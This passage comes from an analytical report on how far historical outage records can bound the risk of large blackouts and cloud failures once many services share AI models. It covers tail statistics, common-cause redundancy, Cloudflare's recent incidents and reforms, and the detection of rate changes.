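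### The precedent from hydrology

Water engineers have had a similar argument about stationarity, the traditional assumption that river flows will keep varying within the same range as in the past. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that climate change had made this unsafe as "a central, default assumption". This mattered because, as they noted, the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure designed to last for decades.

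One reply is that engineers can keep the old data and drop the assumption that nothing changes. Suppose a river had 20 large floods in the first thirty years of a record and 40 in the next thirty. An engineer who assumes stationarity would expect one a year. Another engineer lets the yearly rate grow steadily, using the formula

rate in year t = r × e^(gt)

where r is the rate at the start and g is the growth rate. The two flood counts imply that the rate doubles every thirty years and has now reached about 1.8 floods a year. This estimate uses all sixty years of data, including the years when floods were rarer. The original paper is compatible with this approach. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management*, its authors wrote that models should synthesise observations but can never replace them.

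Hines and colleagues used a simple version of this method when they adjusted the sizes of old blackouts for growth in demand. An analyst could go further and let the rate or slope depend on the share of services that use the same AI model. But estimating that effect requires data on outages from periods when the share was low and periods when it was high, and companies have used advanced AI for only a few years. Climate scientists can partly fill such gaps with physical models of the atmosphere, but AI has no equivalent yet. Changing parameters can describe more frequent outages or a flatter slope, and an engineer can calculate a new maximum from the network, but neither approach can estimate the frequency of a type of failure that has never happened.

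### A lower limit on risk

The arguments above do not support the much stronger claim that past outages are uninformative about future ones. Storms will still bring down power lines, and ordinary software will still have bugs. If AI adds new causes of failure and leaves the old ones in place, the new risk adds to the old. In the illustration, a risk of once in 20 years became once in 14. The record then still gives a lower limit on risk, but no longer an upper limit.

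Taleb's work supports the same reading. One enormous event can prove that a tail is heavier than people thought, but a run of quiet years can't prove that it is light. Argentina's stock market fell so far on 12 August 2019 that that day alone showed its tail was heavier than earlier data had suggested. Showing that the tail was lighter would take a very long time. An electricity company whose records imply a 1-in-100-year outage of one million customers should therefore treat that as the minimum to prepare for.

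Even this lower limit would not hold if AI prevented many of the old failures. The Bank of England expects that AI could improve firms' risk management and help them detect cyberattacks, and an electricity company might use it to find equipment that is about to fail. The old curve could then overstate the risk of ordinary outages while still understating the risk of the largest ones.

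## The case that redundancy and monitoring will offset the new risks

Companies that run data centres and cloud services respond to outages by adding backups, monitoring their equipment more closely and releasing software more cautiously. Many engineers expect this work to keep pace with any new risks from AI, and several years of falling outage rates support that view. If they are right, a curve fitted to past outages is still reliable and may even overstate the risk. This holds for the largest outages only if the precautions work against them, and most of the evidence concerns ordinary outages.

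### Fewer outages per data centre

The most widely used outage figures come from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and surveys their operators. In its 2025 global survey, half of the 754 operators who answered the question reported an "impactful" outage in the past three years (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, *Annual outage analysis 2026*, 2026). The share was 74% in 2020 and has fallen every year since. If outages happen at random, the average operator's rate has roughly halved, from about 0.45 a year to 0.23.

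The improvement has slowed. The latest fall in the share of operators who had an outage, from 53% to 50%, is small enough to be chance in a survey of this size. Serious outages have not become less common recently. Of the operators who had an outage, 10% rated their worst one as serious or severe, compared with 9% a year earlier, which is about 5% of all operators in each survey. The 2025 figure represents about 40 operators, and only about a dozen of them had an outage in the top category, too few to reveal a change in the frequency of the worst outages.

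The analysts also ran a smaller survey of more than 450 operators in early 2026. Nearly one in five reported no IT service outages of any kind in three years, nine percentage points more than in 2024. The analysts think automatic rerouting and better monitoring explain part of this. Operators most often named monitoring and analytics as an effective investment (53%).

Uptime Institute's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026) reports that the total number of data centre outages is still rising even though the rate per site is falling, because the industry is growing faster than the rate is falling. If each site has a third fewer outages but the number of sites doubles, the total rises by a third. An operator cares about the rate per site, but a government or an insurer with many customers needs the total. Each outage may also affect more people. Donnellan and colleagues attribute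 the rising cost of outages mainly to the growing number of businesses that depend on a single data centre or zone.

The surveys are also weakest in the areas most relevant to AI. The analysts do not yet focus on very large AI data centres, most of which opened recently. Only 39% of operators include systemic risk from outside suppliers in their risk assessments, while 83% include their own operations.

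### How operators keep an outage small

Cloud companies divide each region into zones, groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that a fire or power cut should stop only one zone. Monitoring software checks whether each copy of a service is responding. If a copy fails, the software sends its users to a copy in another zone (failover). This protects customers only if they pay to run their services in more than one zone.

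The switch to a backup can also go wrong. In October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut the mains supply to one of Google's three London zones. Google's services had problems for about six hours, which affected banks, courts and hospitals. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google blamed a misconfigured controller as well as the cable. Such failures are common. When Donnellan and colleagues asked operators what usually caused their major power-related outages, the top answers were battery systems, transfer switches and generators, all of which provide or connect backup power. This is partly because a mains failure that the backup handles isn't counted as an outage.

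Zones do not help if every copy of a service receives the same faulty update, so engineers use staged rollouts. Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects many companies' websites, releases new software to its own employees first, then to free users, then to a growing share of customers. Each team decides in advance which measurements would indicate a failed release. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that if a release fails at any stage, the system restores the old version without waiting for a person, a process called automatic rollback.

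Suppose a company releases each update to 1% of its customers first, and a faulty update would cause an outage for every customer it reaches. If monitoring catches 19 out of 20 such updates at that stage, outages that affect all customers become 20 times rarer. This greatly lowers a bound on their yearly probability but not on their maximum size, because an update that monitoring misses still reaches everyone. The missed faults will tend to be those that appear late, for example on a particular date or under heavy load.

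### What AI can contribute

AI models can read the logs and measurements from thousands of machines and suggest what went wrong, which could shorten outages. In *OpenRCA* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave AI agents 335 real software failures to diagnose, and the best agent, which used Claude 3.5, solved about 11% of them. Models have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to what current ones can do. AI services also fail. Haranas's list of the year's biggest outages includes those of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so an operator who uses a model for repairs also needs a way to work without it.

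The results are stronger for preventing faults. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program has some property, such as never crashing. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are shared code that other programs use. Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if any make it crash. Claude turned the fuzz tests into precise statements and proved that the test programs could not crash with a memory error on *any* input up to a set size. The proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026), but nobody has to read them, because a separate program checks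 each step.

Proofs that software is free of certain errors could prevent some common-mode failures. The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed computers because the software tried to read past the end of a list, a type of memory error that such proofs can rule out. If thousands of organisations use the same library, one proof protects all of them, so sharing the library reduces the risk.

A formal proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that now that AI has made proofs easier to produce, the hard part is specifying what the software should do. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the method but also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Anthropic's proofs, for example, cover programs that do one thing at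 a time, so they would not have caught the timing flaw behind Amazon's database failure in October 2025. However, Tolmach and Klaus also describe how the head of Claude Code used a few short prompts to get AI fixes for bugs in an Anthropic toolkit, including some that depended on timing. But finding more bugs means installing more patches, and security patching caused outages in November 2026.

### Backups that fail together

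Redundancy looks very powerful if backups fail independently. If a service has three units, any one of which can keep it running, and each is down 1% of the time, all three are down together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Nuclear engineers found this kind of estimate too optimistic and in the 1970s began to correct it with the beta factor, β, the share of a unit's failures whose cause also disables all the others. If p is the probability that a unit is down, the probability that all n units are down together is approximately

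βp + [(1 − β)p]^n

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that separate failures coincide. With β = 5% and three units, the first is 0.0005 and the second is less than 0.000001. The probability that all three units are down is therefore about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the original estimate.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two units | Three units | Four units |
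|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 480 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |

When β, the share of a unit's failures that disable every unit at once, is 5%, adding a fourth unit barely reduces the chance of total failure, but cutting β to 1% makes total failure about five times rarer. A company that relies on one AI model would therefore gain more from a backup with a different design than from another copy of the same model. Different designs do not guarantee independent failures, however, because programmers working separately in experiments have made some of the same mistakes.

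The model is crude because it assumes that a shared fault always disables every unit. It also requires a value for β, and nobody has a long record of failures to estimate it from for services that share AI models. Even so, it shows how redundancy can reduce outages on average without preventing the rare failures that disable every unit at once. Backups prevent nearly all the outages that a single faulty unit would have caused. In the example with three units and a β of 5%, more than 99% of the remaining total failures have a common cause.

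### Safety measures that make large failures worse

Some precautions may even make large failures more frequent. Newman, Carreras and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, using a computer model of a power grid. The model includes the feedback behind self-organised criticality, in which engineers add capacity after each blackout and growing demand then uses it up. Lines fail at random, and a failed line's power moves to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn.

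The researchers then added measures to prevent blackouts to their model. One measure represents operators who can always handle a few overloaded lines but not many at once. Small blackouts became rarer, as intended, but in some cases large ones became more frequent. In the model, small blackouts prompt engineers to strengthen the grid. Without them, demand keeps growing and more lines run close to their limits, so a disturbance too big for the operators spreads further. *The Dynamics of Blackouts in Power Transmission Systems and other Infrastructure Systems*, a web page that lists the group's work, calls the results of its studies on prevention "often counter intuitive".

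This result comes from a simulation and depends heavily on the rule that engineers upgrade lines only after a blackout. If they also strengthened lines that had nearly overloaded, preventing small blackouts would do less harm. Similarly, a cloud provider whose software automatically reverses hundreds of faulty changes could face the same problem if nobody investigates them. It could avoid this by treating each reversal as if it had been an outage.

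The political scientist Scott Sagan found similar problems in organisations. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, and *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) explains how backups can make a system less safe. A safety device adds complexity and can itself start an accident. In 1966 a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a precaution came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, melting some of the fuel. People may also check less carefully if they know someone else is checking, which could happen to engineers who review code after an AI model has approved it. Managers who feel protected by a backup may run the system harder, much as grid operators may use better technology to carry more power.

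Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. From the 1980s, they studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. On a carrier, several people listen to the same radio channels to catch one another's mistakes, and junior sailors can stop a landing if they see a hazard. Crews rehearse emergencies constantly, and officers praise people who report their own errors. On this evidence, overlapping checks do not have to make people careless. In *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), his reply to Sagan's book, La Porte objected that the group had tried to describe what unusually safe organisations did, and had never claimed that organisations could prevent every accident.

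This reply is reasonable, but it gives planners little help with rare, severe failures. The researchers chose organisations with good safety records, and a few safe decades don't rule out a rare catastrophe. The practices also depend on people having time to act. A sailor has at least a few seconds to wave off an aircraft, whereas a faulty setting can spread across a worldwide computer network before anyone notices it. Skilled staff can help in such a system only if engineers first slow the rollout of changes.

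### Cloudflare's reforms

Cloudflare has tried to do this, and its published reports are detailed enough to test how well it worked. On 18 November 2025, its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes because of an automatic update to a machine-learning system that distinguishes bots from human visitors. The update produced a file that other software could not read, and that software crashed instead of ignoring the file. On 5 December, a change to a security tool stopped traffic to 28% of the applications on the network for about 25 minutes.

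Cloudflare already released software in stages, but it sent changes in settings to nearly all its servers within seconds. Both outages began with such a change. In the plan it published that December, the company promised to stage these changes too, and to make each service cope when another fails. It also promised to make sure its engineers could reach the tools they needed in an emergency, because its security systems had kept some of them out.

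More failures occurred while this work was under way. On 22 January 2026, an automated change in Miami sent the wrong routing information to neighbouring networks. Cloudflare described the error as very similar to one in 2020 (*Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, 2026).

The failure of 20 February came from the reform. Some customers have their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare tells the rest of the internet how to reach them. Staff used to delete unwanted blocks by hand, which was risky, so engineers wrote a program to do it as part of the resilience work. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the program should have requested only the blocks awaiting deletion. It left part of the request empty, so the server returned every block, and the program began to delete them all. Testing had missed the error because it covered only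 the steps a customer would take.

The program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. The report's timeline has the last ones restored about five hours after the trouble began, but the report gives the total duration as six hours and seven minutes. Some customers could restore their own addresses from Cloudflare's website. Laravel (2026), which hosts applications for software developers, tried this but found its addresses locked, and its service was down for about three and a quarter hours.

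Hochstein (2026) points out in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the failure. This is an example of Sagan's first warning. But the outage was smaller than the two before it, which Tuber and Trumic attribute to the program withdrawing the blocks gradually. It withdrew about 22 a minute, so if an automatic check or an AI model had stopped it after ten minutes, only about 220 would have been withdrawn. Cloudflare planned a check of this kind. It was also building a faster way to undo bad changes, but that was not ready in time.

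Cloudflare finished the programme in April. According to Cloudflare (2026), most changes to settings now go out in stages. If a service receives settings it cannot read, it keeps the last version that worked. AI models check all new code against rules drawn from earlier incidents, and more than 200 staff have rehearsed emergency access. The company says this work would have prevented the November and December outages. The claim is plausible, but preventing those outages is not a demanding test, since the engineers already knew exactly what had gone wrong.

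Cloudflare's record after the reforms is a better test. February's outage is the only Cloudflare failure on the list that Haranas published in early December, which suggests about seven months without a very large one. If the company would otherwise have had two a year, the chance of so long a gap by luck alone is about 30%, so the record is encouraging but does not yet show that the reforms worked. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026), a tracker that counts incidents of any severity, shows between 78 and 101 a month from April to October, with no clear fall. This is weak evidence against the reforms, because the tracker started only as the programme was ending and the aim was to keep failures small, which a count of incidents does not measure.

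### Data that would show an effect on the largest outages

A company can have far fewer outages and still face a greater risk of a disaster. Suppose its reforms halve the number of outages above some threshold, but the tail index α falls from 1 to 0.8 because most of the remaining faults affect several systems at once. The reforms would look successful in the company's yearly count, but outages more than 32 times the threshold would be as frequent as before, and those more than 1,000 times the threshold would be about twice as frequent.

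To find out whether precautions reduce the largest outages, analysts need the total number of large outages, not a rate per site, with size measured by the amount of activity each outage stops. Because such outages are rare, records of the faults that operators caught would also be useful. For each faulty change, a provider could publish the share of customers it had reached when the system reversed it. Suppose that out of 100 faulty changes in a year, 90 stop at 1% of customers, nine reach 10% and one reaches everyone. If reforms reduce the first group to 45 but leave the other two unchanged, they have made small outages less frequent without reducing the largest ones.

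Operators could estimate β in a similar way, by recording how often a fault in a main system also disables its backup, both in real failures and in drills. This takes more data than most operators have. If 5% of failures are shared, an operator needs about 60 recorded failures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one shared one. The nuclear industry dealt with this by pooling records from many power stations, and cloud providers would probably have to do the same.

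## How far a fitted tail reaches, and how soon a change would show

Even if AI did not change how often large outages happen or the range of their sizes, a planner with a few decades of records could state some bounds much more precisely than others. Similar arithmetic determines how long it would take to notice if AI did change them.

### A size with a stated yearly probability

Outage records are most useful for estimating the failure size that has a given probability of being exceeded in a year. The simplest method is to count how often past failures exceeded a given size. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013), in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed*, calculate that an analyst must see an event 11 times to know its probability to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence. According to Carreras and colleagues, the western North American grid has a blackout above 10,000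 MW about once in 11 years, so observing 11 of them would take about 120 years.

Fitting a curve is faster, because the many smaller blackouts help to determine the slope. The western grid's α, fitted to 22 years of data, has a standard error of 0.10. If the true slope is two standard errors away from the estimate, the predicted frequency of blackouts above S megawatts is wrong by a factor of

(S / 260)^0.2

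where 260 MW is the threshold at which the tail begins. At 10,000 MW the factor is about two, so 22 years of curve fitting are about as precise as 120 years of counting. At 150,000 MW, roughly the size of a blackout of the entire western grid, the factor is 3.6. The fitted line implies a blackout that large about once in 110 years, with a range from once in 30 years to once in 390. That is a wide range, but a planner can use it.

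The extra precision comes from assuming that the line stays straight far beyond the data. The largest western blackout on record was 30,390 MW, a fifth of the size used in the last calculation.

### Averages that never settle

Expected loss is much harder to estimate because it depends heavily on the largest event in the record. Under a power law, the largest of n outages is typically about n^(1/α) times the threshold, so it adds about n^(1/α − 1) times the threshold to the average.

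The average outage size settles down as the record grows only if the tail exponent α is above 1. If α = 2, the largest of 100 outages is about ten times the threshold and adds 0.1 thresholds to the average, while the largest of 10,000 is about 100 times the threshold and adds only 0.01. If α = 0.75, the largest of 100 is about 460 times the threshold and adds 4.6, and the largest of 10,000 is about 215,000 times the threshold and adds 22. The average then keeps rising however long the record is, and the mean of the distribution is infinite.

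When α is between 1 and 2, outages above the threshold have a finite average size, equal to α/(α − 1) times the threshold. But a small error in estimating α changes that average a lot. It is 4.3 times the threshold when α is 1.3 and 11 times when α is 1.1. The usual margin of error doesn't work here either, because it depends on the average of the squared sizes. Squaring the sizes halves α, so that average is infinite whenever α is 2 or less.

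Aaron Clauset (2019) illustrates this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* by imagining that Americans' heights follow a power law, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured people in random order would see long runs of tiny people and then, rarely, a giant who sharply raised the running average.

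Real outages have a maximum size, so their true average is finite. Ahmad and Dobson (2025) tested whether this makes the average possible to estimate, using blackout costs at five US utilities. They multiplied the customer-hours lost in each event by an average cost per hour and kept the most expensive 10% of events (5% at the fifth utility). They then extended the tail to a month-long blackout of every customer, using either a power law or a lognormal curve. The table gives the standard error of the average cost as a percentage of that average. The last column gives the error when they averaged the logarithms of the costs instead.

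| Utility | Large events | α | Error of average, power law | Error of average, lognormal | Error of log average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 572 | 0.83 | 144% | 138% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 271 | 0.73 | 170% | 153% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 384 | 0.75 | 105% | 65% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 701 | 1.00 | 146% | 89% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 325 | 1.47 | 66% | 13% | 2.6% |

With a power-law tail, the error in the average is larger than the average at four of the utilities, even after 6 to 17 years of data. At the fifth, which is mainly urban, a lognormal curve gives a tolerable error. The last column makes the logarithms look slightly more accurate than they are, because the percentage error of a logarithm depends on whether the amounts are in dollars or cents. The error of α does not depend on the unit, and it is between 4% and 6% at all five utilities.

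This is why the two engineers reject conditional value at risk, a popular measure in finance. It is the average of the losses above a threshold, called the value at risk, that events exceed with a stated probability. Suppose ten losses exceed the value at risk, nine of £1 million and one of £11 million. Their average is £2 million. If the largest had been £110 million, the average would have been nearly £12 million, but the value at risk would have been the same.

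Taking logarithms solves the statistical problem but changes what the average measures. At the third utility, the log average corresponds to about $9 per customer for a large event, while the costliest event came to $3,523 per customer. An engineer can use the log average to see whether the grid is getting better or worse, but premiums based on it would be too low to keep an insurer solvent.

Carreras and colleagues found the same instability on the western grid. They used its 111 blackouts of at least 100 MW to generate 200,000 artificial ones, equivalent to 40,000 years of operation. The overall average size was about 1,500 MW, but single-year averages came within 500 MW of that only 15% of the time. Two-thirds of them were below 1,000 MW, so a typical year makes the grid look safer than it is. Even ten-year averages came within 500 MW of the overall average only about half the time.

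The researchers also added one imaginary blackout of 150,000 MW to the real record. If costs rise in proportion to size, this doubled the estimated risk from blackouts above 1,000 MW. They thought it more realistic that costs rise with the 1.5th power of size. On that assumption the risk became nearly five times as large, so the single added event outweighed everything else in 22 years of data. Any estimate of expected loss from such a record depends mainly on whether the record includes the worst event.

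An insurer normally deals with unpredictable losses by sharing them, but sharing can make very large losses more likely when α is below 1. Suppose two banks face independent losses with the same tail index, and they split both equally. Each bank then loses more than some large amount x if either original loss exceeds about 2x, which is 2^(1 − α) times as likely as a single loss above x. Sharing therefore halves the chance of a very large loss when α = 2, but raises it by 19% when α = 0.75.

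*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) applies this reasoning to six business lines in banking, where estimated losses from failed processes and systems had infinite means. It advises holding only one such risk. In practice, the size of an economy or a contract limits every loss, so the penalty for sharing disappears near that limit. An insurer can restore the benefits of sharing by capping what it pays for each event.

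### The end of the curve

An absolute maximum for blackout size has to come from the size of the network, and outage records give no information about the shape of the curve just below it. Carreras and colleagues point out that their data contain no blackout of all or nearly all of a North American interconnection. Such blackouts may be so rare that none has happened yet, or they may be almost impossible.

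In models where failures spread weakly, medium-sized blackouts follow the power law, but the largest are much rarer than it implies. If failures spread more strongly, the largest blackouts can be more likely than the power law implies. The estimate of once in 110 years for a collapse of the western grid could therefore be far too high or far too low, and more data on ordinary blackouts would not show which.

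The change from one case to the other may be abrupt. *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) describes evidence from models that the risk of a cascade rises sharply once the load on a grid passes a critical level. If so, a company that added data centres to a busy grid might see little change in outages until the load was close to that level.

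Some engineers have given up on estimating the probability of a total shutdown from records or models. Bell et al. (2020), in *Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement*, argue that these events are very rare and take a different path each time, so they use a formal procedure to combine expert judgements instead.

### What an empty record proves

If a type of failure has never happened, the record contains no events to fit, but it still limits how common the failure can be. If an event happens at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T years without an event, an analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/T, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

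Thirty years without an event show only that its rate is below about 0.1 a year, or once in ten years. A collapse of the western grid, expected once in 110 years, would be missing from a 22-year record 82% of the time. To show that an event happens less often than once in 1,000 years, an analyst would need 3,000 years without one.

Carmakers have the same difficulty. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND Corporation calculation that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show a death rate of no more than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the distances required.

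A car company can collect data faster by building more cars. Similarly, a hundred electricity companies could pool thirty years of records each to get 3,000 company-years. But pooling works only if the companies fail independently. If they all rely on one AI model, a flaw in it would disable them together, so for that type of failure their pooled records amount to only thirty years.

The rule also applies only to the years since the last important change. If companies started to depend on AI three years ago and nothing terrible has happened since, the rule puts the current rate of terrible failures below one a year. Earlier decades without such failures are evidence only about causes of failure that AI hasn't affected.

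### How long a change takes to show

Suppose a type of large outage used to happen once in ten years and now happens once in five. By convention, a statistician accepts evidence of a change only if it had less than a 5% chance of arising under the old rate (5% significance). The test should also detect a real doubling at least 80% of the time (80% power). A standard approximation for the number of years needed is

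T = [(1.645√λ₀ + 0.842√λ₁) / (λ₁ − λ₀)]²

where λ₀ is the old yearly rate and λ₁ the new one. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, T is 80 years.

The approximation slightly underestimates the time needed. At the old rate, 80 years produce eight outages on average. The chance of 13 or more is 6%, which is just too high, so the statistician needs at least 14 to detect a change. At the doubled rate, the chance of at least 14 outages in 80 years is only 73%. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur, gives about 91 years. The table shows the same calculation for larger changes.

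| Rise in frequency | Years of data needed | Outages that would show a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 91 | 15 |
| 3 times | 30 | 7 |
| 5 times | 11 | 4 |
| 10 times | 3 | 2 |

These times are proportional to the original average time between outages. Confirming that an outage has become twice as frequent takes nine years if it used to happen once a year, and about 900 years if it used to happen once a century.

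The table also assumes that the statistician knows the old rate exactly. Thirty years of old records might contain only three outages from which to estimate it. With so few, a test at 5% significance would detect the doubling only about one time in five, even if unlimited years of new records made the new rate known exactly.

An outage record can still rule out large changes quickly. If AI had made once-in-a-decade outages ten times more frequent, three years of records would probably show it. A planner who has seen no surge can reject the most alarming claims about ordinary large outages, but has no evidence against a doubling in their frequency.

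### The long peace

Historians and political scientists have had a similar dispute about wars. States have fought few large wars with each other since 1945, and many researchers attribute this "long peace" to democracy, trade and alliances. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, asked whether the peace could be luck.

The record covers 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Their sizes have a very heavy tail, with an α of 0.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

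The rate had halved. At the earlier rate, the later period would have had about ten large wars, and the chance of five or fewer would have been roughly 5%. That figure overstates the evidence for a change, because researchers chose the starting date after they had seen the quiet period. To avoid this problem, Clauset kept the dates of the wars, gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record, and repeated this many times. About 62% of these artificial histories had a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one, even though the underlying risk never changed.

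Clauset then calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before luck became an implausible explanation. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. Clauset accepts that the small number of large wars makes the test weak, and that it can rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller real one.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, found evidence of a change sooner by modelling wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest. They concluded that the pattern had probably changed, most likely in 1950. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* describes a further disagreement over method. Clauset and Braumoeller each fitted power laws to the wars before and after the end of the Second World War. Neither found a significant difference in slope, and both took this as a sign of continuity. With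 so few large wars, though, a real difference could easily go undetected.

Similarly, if ten years pass without an AI-related disaster, the count of disasters will not settle whether to credit redundancy or luck. In an interview with Nautilus, *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset suggested that a model of wars that included who fought, where and why might need fewer years to detect a change. For outages, the equivalent would be data on which services share a model, a supplier or a data centre.

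### Faster signals

Analysts can detect a change sooner if they use events more common than disasters, for example to estimate the slope of the tail, α. If α falls from 1 to 0.8, about 120 large events are enough to detect the change with the usual significance and power, provided the old slope is well known. A grid with five such events a year would take 24 years to record that many. The local utilities that Ahmad and Dobson studied had between 40 and 134 a year, so they would need one to three years.

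This works if small and large outages have the same causes, so that a change in one appears in the other. It would miss a new type of failure that produces only enormous outages.

Another approach is to measure how readily failures spread. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) sorted power line failures into parents and the child failures that followed them, and found an average of 0.28 children per parent. Each initial failure therefore led, on average, to 1/(1 − 0.28), or about 1.4, failures in total, including itself. This spreading raised the share of events with more than five failed lines from 0.2% to 2.7%. If the average number of children per parent rose to 0.64, the total would double to 2.8 failures, and as the average approached one, the total would grow without limit. Carreras and colleagues note that this average has no heavy tail, so a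 large utility can estimate it from a single year of data.

Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, used a similar idea to estimate the probability of long cascades directly. The data were 10,942 line failures over 14 years at one North American utility. If more than an hour passed between failures, Dobson counted a new cascade. Within a cascade, failures less than a minute apart belonged to the same generation. The number of generations, G, closely followed

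P(G = k) = 1 / (ζ(s) k^s)

where ζ(s) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The utility's s was about 3. With that value, 17% of cascades get past the first generation, but 38% of those that reach the second continue to a third, and 52% of those continue to a fourth. A cascade becomes harder to stop the longer it lasts. About one in 200 reaches ten generations, rising to one in 27 during storms, when s falls to 2.2.

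According to Dobson, a thousand cascades are enough to estimate the probability of these long ones to within a factor of 1.5. The paper gives the time needed as 1.3 years, but that figure appears to be based on the rate of line failures instead of cascades. At the observed rate of 6,687 cascades in 14 years, a thousand would take about two years, which is still far quicker than waiting for large blackouts.

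*The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) extended the method to the automatic protection devices that disconnect lines faster than people can react. It found slopes of 4.09 and 4.17 for two US grids. A lower slope means that failures spread further. Dobson suggests testing the method on other infrastructure, where the main condition is that the number of generations also forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. A cloud provider could try something similar by recording the order in which dependent services fail.

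Even if it does, measures of spread between generations would miss the failures that worry people most about shared AI models. When a faulty update disables thousands of organisations at once, they all fail in the first generation and nothing spreads. Very fast cascades cause a similar problem. The Iberian blackout took about 90 seconds, so it might count as one generation under Dobson's rules. An analyst would have to use much shorter intervals for software, and record both the number of generations and how many services fail in each.

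Near misses, meaning faults that operators catch in time to prevent a disaster, may be the most informative signal because they can also reveal common-mode failures. If a service has five near misses a year, a doubling shows up in about two years. To bound disasters from this rate, an analyst has to assume that a constant share of faults become disasters instead of near misses. If that share is one in 50, a disaster happens about once every ten years. If faster software leaves operators less time and the share rises to one in ten, disasters become five times as frequent, while near misses fall slightly because operators catch fewer of the faults.

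## Disasters that people stopped and the record does not show

An outage record describes what happened after people tried to limit the damage. If operators save the rest of the grid by cutting off one district, the record shows a small blackout. A fault that an engineer removes before it disrupts anything doesn't appear at all. This loss of large events from the record is called hidden truncation.

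Outage records leave out the disasters that people prevented. This does not make a forecast wrong as long as people keep rescuing systems as often as before, because past outage statistics already reflect their help. The forecast goes wrong if people become less effective at rescuing systems, for example because software acts too fast for them to follow or because they have lost practice. Disasters can then become more common even if the number of faults stays the same.

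### How the US record counts a rescue

American electricity companies report emergencies on the Department of Energy's *DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*. They must report uncontrolled losses of 300 MW or more that last over 15 minutes, and load shedding (deliberately disconnecting customers to protect the rest of the grid) of 100 MW or more. In both cases they enter the demand and the number of customers affected, but these figures don't measure any larger outage that operators prevented. The blackout data that Carreras and colleagues analysed came from reports with the same two thresholds, so their curve includes both uncontrolled losses and outages that operators caused to protect the grid.

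In February 2021 a severe freeze hit Texas and neighbouring states. On the evening of the 16th, after two big generating units failed, MISO, which runs a large grid in the central United States, could not import enough power for its southern area. It cut off 700 MW of demand to avoid "widespread cascading outages", according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees grid reliability. The tail that Carreras and colleagues fitted to North American blackouts starts at 850 MW, so a 700 MW event would be too small to count in it.

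### The arithmetic of rescue

Suppose a grid has one potential disaster a year and people stop 90% of them. The record will show one disaster a decade. If automation lowers the share they stop to 80%, it will show one every five years. In general,

recorded disasters per year = λ(1 − r)

where λ is the yearly number of potential disasters and r is the share that people stop. The better the rescuers are, the more a small decline matters. A fall from 50% to 40% raises the number of disasters by a fifth, but a fall from 99% to 98% doubles it.

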